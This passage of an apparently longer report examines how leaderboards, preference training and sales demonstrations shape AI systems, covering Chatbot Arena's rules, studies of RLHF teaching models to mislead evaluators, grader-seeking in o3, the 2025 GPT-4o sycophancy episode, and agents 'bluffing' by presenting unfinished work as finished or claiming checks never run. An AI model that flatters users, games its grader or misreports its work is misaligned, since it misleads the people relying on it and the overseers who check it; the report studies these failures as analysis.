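When the top models have close scores, a few votes can also determine which ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case because the method selects the most influential votes to remove. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller comparison that uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, were notably more stable.

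The benefits agency can still use a leaderboard to learn which models are far behind. Mistaking the second-best model for the best does little harm if the two are nearly equal. The agency should treat the leading models as tied and choose among them by testing them on its own cases, or by price.

### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute. The table compares Singh and colleagues' recommendations with the Arena policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

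| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and forbid withdrawals | Not adopted. Arena gives private results only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted. Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than others |
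| Show models to voters in the way that best reduces uncertainty | Partly adopted. Models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

Arena does treat public models more strictly. Once it starts testing one, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

When a developer releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes". Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier ones, but the policy does not define "enough" or specify whether the old votes still count. In 2025, the operators had proposed 2,000 fresh votes for developers that tested more than ten models at once. If the old votes still counted, the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would still score about 8 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes.

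Other rules address the Maverick problem. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or that are due for release within two weeks. For a model awaiting release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model and lists it again only after a new evaluation.

Arena seems to have closed a smaller gap in its rules during 2026. Its April policy let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. A developer could have used this prompt to make the model's answers more attractive on the arena than they were for ordinary customers. The October version no longer includes this permission.

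The agency still has to check that it is buying what people voted on. A vendor's assistant may use a model from the leaderboard but add its own instructions, documents and software, any of which can change how often the assistant is right. The agency also can't tell from the rating how many variants the developer tried first.

### Arena's customers

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, compares Arena to a television ratings business and describes it as selling its users' preferences back to AI developers. Sacra estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it began charging for evaluations. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in a January 2026 funding round, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion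 in New Funding Round*.

Arena has a reason to keep private testing attractive to developers. They pay partly to learn how people respond to their unreleased models, and a rule that made every result public would probably drive some of them away. They also supply the models that bring visitors to the site.

But a conflict of interest is not evidence that Arena has changed anyone's score. The practices that Singh and colleagues criticised predate the paid service, so its revenue can't have caused them. However, Arena already had investors, and it announced $100 million in funding in May 2025, according to LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. Cohere, where several of the critics worked, also had an interest in the outcome, since it would gain from rules that limited its larger rivals.

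Arena has published its rating software and some of its votes, so anyone can recalculate ratings from those votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes contests involving privately tested models from the data it releases, so outsiders can't check private testing this way. They recommended that developers disclose the number of variants tested before each launch. With that number and the vote counts, a reader could estimate how much of a new model's score was luck, even if the individual results stayed private.

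## Does the pressure change how models are trained and behave?

The incentive effect would do more damage if the pressure that led Meta to make a special arena version of Llama 4 also changed the models people use. For that to happen, developers have to train on people's approval, the training has to make models more convincing without making them more correct, and the change has to remain in the released products.

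### How approval becomes a training signal

Most chat models go through preference training, which borrows its mathematics from the same source as arenas. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the style-control formula. An arena rates whole models this way, and a reward model rates single answers. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

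The second step can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. If the training fully succeeds, the odds that the model gives answer A rather than answer B are multiplied by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose the reward model has picked up the preference for length that LMSYS measured, so that the longer of two answers scores 0.249 higher and wins 56% of the time. Take a chat model that used to give the longer and the shorter answer equally often. If λ is 1, it will now give the longer one 56% of the time, which simply copies the voters. If λ is 0.1, a setting that researchers often use, the factor is about 12, and the model will give the longer answer 92% of the time.

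Real training usually stops short of that limit, but experiments suggest a similar effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training, as measured by an AI judge comparing the answers.

A reward model can learn about correctness only from what the people comparing answers notice. If they can't tell which of two replies about housing benefit is right, their choices contain no information about correctness, and if they lean slightly towards the more confident reply, the model will learn to reward confidence instead.

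### Training on arena votes

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of one model on mixtures containing different shares of arena data, then compared them on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of it. (The "112%" gain in the paper's abstract is this increase relative to the starting 23.5%.) Scores improved little on tests from outside the arena, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge.

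The model may have learned to please, or it may have become better at the kinds of question that arena visitors ask. ArenaHard scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The lack of improvement elsewhere suggests only that what the model learned was narrow.

LMArena objected that the experiment did not provide evidence about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by an AI judge, with no human votes. The objection is fair, and it matters more because some AI judges strongly favour formatted text. The experiment showed that arena data helps a model score better with that kind of judge.

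In October 2026, Arena reported training image models on five million of its own votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit written criteria. One model, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, where people vote, and another, Ideogram 4, overtook every open-source model listed. So training on arena votes can raise a model's rank, at least for image models, though it is less clear how much of the rise came from the votes and how much from the written criteria.

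This kind of training suits image models well because looking good is a large part of what buyers want from a picture, but image developers reward other qualities too. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models for how attractive a picture is, how well it matches the request and how faithfully it renders a portrait. A developer of text models could likewise reward correctness separately, if it had a way to measure it.

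It is harder to establish whether the big text developers train on arena votes, but they have the opportunity. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies tend to have several of them. Google said in its Gemma 2 technical report (2024) that it trained on prompts, though not answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations gathered partly on the arena. Knowing what people will ask helps honest developers as well as those who want to game the ranking.

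The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Surge AI describes researchers who "spend months tuning emoji frequency" to climb the leaderboard, and says everyone its writer has spoken to secretly hates the site. Surge AI was launching a rival leaderboard when it wrote this, and nobody has counted how many researchers do this kind of tuning or for how long.

### Whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing

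The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. It is now two years old and used small models, but its design is still hard to fault. People judged a model's work from before and after preference training, with three to ten minutes for each item. The model answered questions about a long passage in one task and wrote programs in the other. Only the researchers knew the right answers.

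After training, people approved of the model's work more often, but it was no better at either task. The share of wrong work that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had set out to train a model that misled people, but it got better at picking or inventing evidence for its answers to the reading questions. Its programs passed the simple tests that an evaluator might write, and were harder to read.

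An effect of that size would matter a lot to the benefits agency. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 of its 100,000 cases wrong and caseworkers, reading quickly, accept 40% of the wrong replies, so applicants receive 4,000 bad letters. If training the assistant raises that share to 64%, they receive 6,400, even though the assistant makes the same number of mistakes as before and would score the same on any accuracy test.

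The experiment used hard tasks on which a small model had little room to improve. For a stronger model, the easiest way to win a judge's approval might be to answer correctly, in which case approval and correctness would rise together. The harm should therefore be greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model and too slow for the evaluator to check, such as some eligibility decisions.

A second experiment, in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), added competition by having language models write rival sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of simulated people, who chose between the texts. The researchers then trained the writing models on the winning texts, and in some runs also on the audience's stated reasons.

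| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so the social media figure means that disinformation nearly tripled from its starting level. The increases occurred even though the models had been told to stay truthful.

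The customers in *Moloch's Bargain* were AI personas who could not return a product, warn a friend or remember the seller. The study therefore lacks every mechanism that Klein and Leffler relied on, and it contains no market, although it is often read as a study of markets. The models were also writing the advertisement, whereas someone buying an AI system needs to know what happens to the product. The result applies most directly to a vendor that uses AI to write its own sales demonstration.

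In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied a much stronger model and a different kind of training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and watched which it did. For the benefits agency, the equivalent would be an assistant taught that its tests reward short replies but applicants need full ones. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

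This suggests that training can teach a model a general habit of working out what the judge rewards, beyond any specific tendency towards long or confident answers. A system with that habit might behave well in front of a panel and differently afterwards, even if its vendor didn't intend it. However, the run left out the safety training that OpenAI gives its products, and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs themselves. Like the other two experiments, it shows that training can have this effect, but none of the three observed a company responding to its customers.

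### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers also compete on benchmarks with fixed right answers, where a polished style should not affect the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests encourage models to guess. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Answering "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess may earn a point, so a model should always guess to maximize its expected score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

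The remedy they propose is one that some school exams have used for decades. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model that is right with probability p can expect a guess to earn

$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, it pays to answer only when more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty openly, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

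OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows apply the penalties.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

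On a leaderboard that counts right answers, o4-mini comes first, but it makes nearly three times as many errors as the more cautious model. Even the cautious model answered too often. More than half of its answers were wrong, and it would have scored higher under either penalty by not answering any questions.

A panel that counts correct answers in a demonstration uses the same scoring rule as these benchmarks. The benefits agency's officials might well mark down an assistant that answered two of their ten questions with "a caseworker should check this", though they would probably welcome that reply in daily use.

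Kalai and colleagues attribute only part of the problem to scoring. They show that a model will make some false statements just from learning to imitate text, because some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely for a model to learn them from patterns. Scoring explains why later training fails to remove the habit of answering anyway. Older evidence suggests that later training can make the problem worse. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was under one percentage point after the initial training and about seven points after the final stages.

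This incentive puts pressure on developers, but they can resist it if their customers care enough about errors. OpenAI released the cautious model after the reckless one and accepted a lower headline score on this test, so the leaderboard was not its only concern.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of approval changing a model's behaviour comes from ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

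OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, the longer *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and the others involved fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

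User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who had been given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company sided with the users, and later described this as the wrong call. In its first account, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

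In this case, a leading developer trained a model partly on approval, selected it partly by approval, and released a worse product as a result. This is the strongest evidence that the full process by which approval changes a model's behaviour happens outside the laboratory. However, OpenAI did not mention leaderboards or sales demonstrations, and the pressure came from its own users' ratings. The Llama 4 episode remains better evidence about competition over rank.

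Users complained publicly about the flattery, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. It also promised to block future launches over similar concerns, even when user trials looked good. Defenders of the market can cite this quick correction, but excessive flattery is obvious to anyone who reads the reply, unlike most wrong answers about eligibility.

### Agents that present unfinished work as finished

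AI agents have a version of the same problem, and it harms buyers more because people tend to delegate a whole job and look only at the result. Arena observed millions of interactions on Agent Arena, its service for ranking agents by how they perform on users' own tasks. When a user asks for several things at once, agents usually attempt all of them, and when they fail, they typically leave one incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the incomplete work as complete when it could have pointed out the gap. Arena calls this "bluffing" and considers it more consequential.

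It uses a related term, "bluster", for an agent that firmly objects to a user's request and then gives way as soon as the user pushes. A panel testing whether an assistant would stand up to a mistaken applicant could easily be impressed by the first reply and never push back.

Bluffing pays when evaluators count what looks finished. Suppose the benefits agency gives two agents 1,000 applications each to process.

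| | Candid agent | Bluffing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly completed | 950 | 930 |
| Failed, and reported as failed | 50 | 10 |
| Failed, but presented as finished | 0 | 60 |
| Looks finished to the agency | 950 | 990 |

The bluffing agent does the job worse but appears to do it better. It sends 60 applicants a wrong or empty decision, while the candid agent hands 50 files back to caseworkers, who will notice the extra work. A developer that trained on the agency's satisfaction would reinforce bluffing, and so would an agency that renewed whichever contract produced fewer returned files.

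In October 2026, Arena began to measure failures like these directly. Its Alignment Index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and what Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* calls "deceptive completion". It compares 27 models across a total of 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena found that models had improved from one generation to the next, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, but that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

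The newest models did better than older ones, which suggests that commercial pressure is not steadily making models more deceptive. But false claims to have run a check persist in the leading products, and busy evaluators reward such claims.

The cause of this behaviour is still unsettled. An agent may claim to have run a test it didn't run because training rewarded reports that sounded complete, because the text it learned from is full of such reports, or because it lost track of a long task. Observing finished products can't show which explanation is right. That would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, as Wen and colleagues did. For the models that people now buy, only the developers have the versions needed for this comparison.

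### Why newer models are more reliable anyway

Models have become better at real work over the same years that arenas and demonstrations became more important. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models in late November using more than a million coding sessions. The table shows successive versions of three models, each at its maximum effort setting.

| Model | Overall index | Task completion |
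|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,263 | 1,243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5 | below the top 15 | 1,246 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 |

Both Claude models gained around 90 points on task completion. GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial exception because it rose on the overall index but fell from fifth to seventh on task completion. The index also includes users' praise and complaints, how agents respond to correction, and command-line errors, so a model can rise without finishing more tasks. A difference of 21 points may be noise, but a buyer would benefit from checking the completion column first.

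Users are also correcting the newest models less often. Arena's original score for handling corrections didn't reflect this, because it counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, while an agent that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September 2026. In October it fixed a similar flaw in its score for command-line errors, which had measured how quickly an agent recovered and ignored sessions without errors. If developers had trained towards the old scores, they would have gained nothing by preventing mistakes.

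Improvement of this kind is strong evidence against the claim that pressure to impress makes AI systems worse over time. It is weaker evidence against the multitask model, which predicts only that reliability will be lower than if buyers had rewarded it more. Total effort has grown enormously, so reliability can improve even if it receives a smaller share of that effort. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose only slightly while accuracy climbed, which is roughly what the multitask model predicts, though reliability may simply be harder to improve.

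A good part of the progress probably comes from training that does not depend on approval. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. An early and well-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. The company avoided a learned reward model because R1-Zero might find ways to exploit it. The share of problems that R1-Zero solved on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

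R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It found that the reward slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people preferred the result. This is a rare case of a developer measuring how much polish reduces performance. The reduction was arguably worth accepting, because people need to follow the reasoning to check it.

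Training a model on checks of whether its work functions can also make it more popular with voters. In November 2026, Arena reported on a method in which an AI agent judges an application by clicking through it as a customer would. Training a model on that reward alone, with no human votes, raised its arena score by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of contests against a model it had previously tied with. Voters rewarded software that worked better, whether or not they noticed the difference. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, effort on the hidden task of making software work had made the visible task of winning votes easier.

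Developers can also train against specific faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, a category that includes deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted while largely preserving the models' general ability. A developer that wants a less flattering model can therefore probably train one without losing much general ability. But these methods target public benchmarks, so they can't address a fault that no benchmark measures. OpenAI lacked such a benchmark for sycophancy in April 2025.

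Checkable tasks also have a weakness, because a model learns to satisfy the check. The programs in Wen's study passed simple tests but were still wrong, and the versions of o3 that sided with their grader learned to do so through reinforcement learning, without any voters. More thorough tests leave less room for this. Software developers can easily write thousands of tests, which may be why the clearest gains are in coding. But nobody can test eligibility letters automatically until officials have worked out the right decision for many cases, including difficult ones.

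## Do buyers discover the gap between a sales demonstration and daily use?

Buyers who can't test a system before paying can still learn about it by using it. But reputation keeps vendors honest only if buyers learn soon enough for the vendor to lose money. In four well-documented cases, people discovered that a product differed from what its maker had shown, but it took them between a day and about two years.

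### Four demonstrations and what lay behind them

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which an AI seems to watch a person's hands and chat about what it sees. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that the AI was actually responding to prompts Google had typed and still images it had taken from the footage. In one scene the AI appears to work out unaided that someone is playing rock, paper, scissors, but Google's blog post on the making of the video shows that the prompt included a hint that it was a game.

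Deseret News (2023) credits Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, with uncovering how Google made the video. In a note under it, Google disclosed that it had shortened the delays and answers, but not that it had used typed prompts and still images. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that a Google vice-president insisted the video was "completely real". That is a fair description of the answers, which Gemini did produce, but the video gave viewers the wrong idea of what using Gemini was like and how much help it needed.

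In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it promoted as a fully autonomous software engineer. A launch video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. About a month later, Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job posting. He found that Devin had not done what the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. Few people could try Devin until Cognition opened it to all customers that December.

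Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks from their work at Answer.AI, a research company, and reported the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI, describes spending $212 on ten tasks. Devin fully completed only the simplest and partly completed one other.

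Only three of the Answer.AI team's 20 tasks succeeded, but these included the first two. The chance of that would have been under 2% if the successes had fallen at random. The team probably began, as most people would, with small, self-contained jobs, such as copying a database into a spreadsheet. A buyer's own short trial can therefore have the same bias as the seller's demonstration. Even after a month, the team couldn't predict which tasks would succeed. One failure looked like a success at first. Devin produced a colour theme for a web page that seemed fine until someone tried to change it and found that it had no effect. The page was showing its default colours.

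Cognition's published benchmark score was a better guide to Devin's ability than its video. At launch, the company reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming issues. That is close to the 15% success rate in the 20 tasks, where Devin succeeded at three. The tasks were different from those in the benchmark, so the match is partly luck, but a buyer who relied on the score rather than the video would have been about right.

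Apple's case involved far more buyers. In June 2024 it presented a new version of its assistant Siri, which it said would draw on the user's personal information, work with whatever was on the screen and carry out tasks in several apps. Apple then promoted these features in advertisements for the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September. In March 2025 it announced that the features would be late and withdrew the advertisements, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026). Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it in autumn 2024.

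Buyers sued within days of the announcement. Apple replied that it had already delivered nearly two dozen other AI features and had said from the start that more would arrive over time. It denies wrongdoing but agreed to pay $250 million. *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action* (2026), a court filing by the buyers' lawyers, sets out the terms. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. Buyers have until December 21 to file claims, and the final hearing is on February 24, 2027 (Levine, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*).

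The settlement covers about 37 million phones, so it costs Apple $6.76 per phone, less than 1% of the $799 launch price of a basic iPhone 16. Each claimant should get $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. If the lawyers receive the full $70 million they may request, about $174 million would remain, enough to pay $25 each on about 7 million phones, just under a fifth of the total. Someone who bought a phone in September 2024 will have waited about two and a half years for the money.

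The fourth product was Nate, a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any website with one tap. In April 2025, US prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that the app's true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on the manual work in 2022. A customer or an investor trying the app would have seen nothing wrong, because the goods arrived.

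| Product | Time until outsiders knew | Main cost to the seller | Did the product improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini video | About a day | Bad publicity | Yes. By spring 2025 users could talk to Gemini about live video from a phone |
| Devin | One month for the video, nine to ten for independent trials | Bad reviews | Yes, by Cognition's own figures |
| New Siri | Nine months | $250 million, if the court approves | Yes, in autumn 2026 |
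| Nate | About two years | The company failed and its founder faces charges | No. It sold its assets in January 2023 |

Reviewers disagree about how good the new Siri is. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was delighted after a month with a test version, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it practical but plain. Cognition reviewed its own product in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which its partner WWT republished, and reported that the share of Devin's code changes accepted by customers had doubled in a year.

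Three of the four demonstrations were therefore reasonable forecasts of what the product would eventually do, but much worse guides to what a buyer would get at the time. Siri's features took about 27 months to arrive. A benefits agency that signed a five-year contract because of a feature delayed that long would go without the feature for 45% of the contract.

### Editing, early promises and fraud

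Different precautions would have protected buyers in these cases. Anyone who asked to talk to Gemini live would have noticed the delays and the need for typed prompts. A live session would also have exposed the missing Siri features, and buyers could then have decided whether the phone was worth its price if those features never arrived. Neither precaution would have worked with Nate, because the app did what the customer asked. Investors needed to inspect its records or talk to the staff who ran it.

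Proving fraud generally requires evidence that the seller knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. Apple's shareholders have brought a separate fraud case over Siri. According to 9to5Mac, Apple argues that nothing proves it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Buyers suing under consumer protection laws often don't have to prove as much about what the company knew, which may help explain why their case settled first. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes the buyers' case as one about timing.

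US regulators have also acted against smaller companies. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general text.

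Workado was vulnerable because it had stated an accuracy figure. Suppose the benefits agency's vendor demonstrates an assistant that answers ten prepared questions correctly, but the assistant then gets one ordinary case in ten wrong. The vendor has probably broken no advertising law, because it never said how often the assistant would be right. An agency that wants legal protection against ordinary errors therefore has to ask for an error rate and put it in the contract.

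### What users can tell from their own experience

The people who exposed these four products were mostly journalists, critics and professional testers. Ordinary users can notice a missing feature, but it seems to be much harder for them to tell whether a working product saves them time.

The best evidence is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of about five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

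| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What the programmers expected beforehand | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
| What METR measured | 119 |

After weeks of daily use, the programmers had barely revised their expectations and still thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, which may have felt easier even though it took longer. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. A vendor would count that as a high renewal rate, and an employer might take it as proof that the tool saved time.

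The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been from about 2% to 39%. It also tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add. In February 2026, METR published results from a larger follow-up. Programmers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

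Even these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those may have been the tasks on which AI helped most. METR concluded that AI had probably become more useful since early 2025, but that it needed a different study design to measure by how much. The follow-up therefore shows that the original slowdown no longer describes the tools, but not that programmers have become better at judging how AI affects their own work.

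The British government ran into a similar problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI assistant to programs such as Word and Excel. In late 2024 it gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. The Government Digital Service, which published the results in June 2025, based this figure on surveys and did not time people's work.

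The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licences over the same period. It surveyed users too, and 72% were satisfied. But it also watched people with and without Copilot do the same tasks.

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making slides | Faster | Worse |
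| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

The department found no robust evidence that the time people reported saving had made them more productive, though it observed only a few people and could have missed a real gain. The results are still informative because Copilot did well at writing fluent prose but badly at data analysis, where mistakes are harder to see. An overall satisfaction score would have hidden that difference.

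Errors in self-reports matter less when a product is cheap. Copilot's list price was then $30 per user per month, so for an employee who costs $30 an hour, it paid for itself by saving one hour a month, or about three minutes per working day. Even if the civil servants overstated their savings eightfold, the purchase was still worthwhile, provided that the quality of their work did not fall. The benefits agency can't rely on a margin like that, because a caseworker who feels quicker but makes more wrong decisions costs applicants money, and a survey of caseworkers would not measure that loss.

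### Professional investors and polished pitches

Perhaps users misjudge AI because they have little at stake and nobody checks their guesses. Start-up investors, by contrast, choose for a living, often after a short presentation, and can lose money if they choose badly. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2021) studied how these investors choose and followed what happened to the firms afterwards, which makes the study the closest field evidence on choosing by presentation.

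Hu and Ma collected more than a thousand videos of founders pitching to accelerators, programmes that give young companies money and advice. They used software to score the founders' facial expressions, tone of voice and choice of words. Founders who came across as warmer and more enthusiastic were more likely to get funding. Among the funded firms, though, those with warmer pitches later performed worse.

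The firms with warmer pitches did worse later, which suggests that investors gave delivery more weight than it deserved. Suppose investors fund any firm that scores at least 10, and a warm delivery adds two points. A firm with a dull pitch then needs a plan that scores 10, while a firm with a warm pitch needs a plan that scores only 8. If warmth were as good a sign of a strong company as those two points imply, the two firms would do equally well later. In a related experiment, Hu and Ma found that delivery worked mainly by giving people inaccurate beliefs about a company, and less by making them enjoy backing a likeable founder.

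Polish can mislead more easily in a pitch than in a software demonstration, which at least shows the product doing something. The founders also differed in ways the videos didn't capture, and some of those differences could have affected later performance. Still, the study suggests that experience and having money at stake are not enough to stop evaluators from overvaluing presentation. Accelerators may learn slowly because they wait years to see how a company turns out, and they never see how the companies they rejected would have done with their help.

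### Whether evaluators are learning

Chatbot Arena voters have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. It included only models whose versions never changed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. Voters often compared fourteen of the pairs in both 2023 and 2024, and for every pair they rejected both answers more often in 2024. The average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The trend persisted after adjusting for harder prompts and changes to the site.

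Part of the change happened within individuals. Voters who stayed on the site for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, though the researchers identified voters by network address, so some may have been several people. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, so people were apparently raising their standards by using AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in one contest did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that voters learned gradually.

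The votes on the site are good evidence that evaluators do not stay impressed for long. By August 2024 the models had improved so much that a typical one would have scored about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time, compared with 19.4% at the start. A developer that left its model unchanged would have seen complaints rise.

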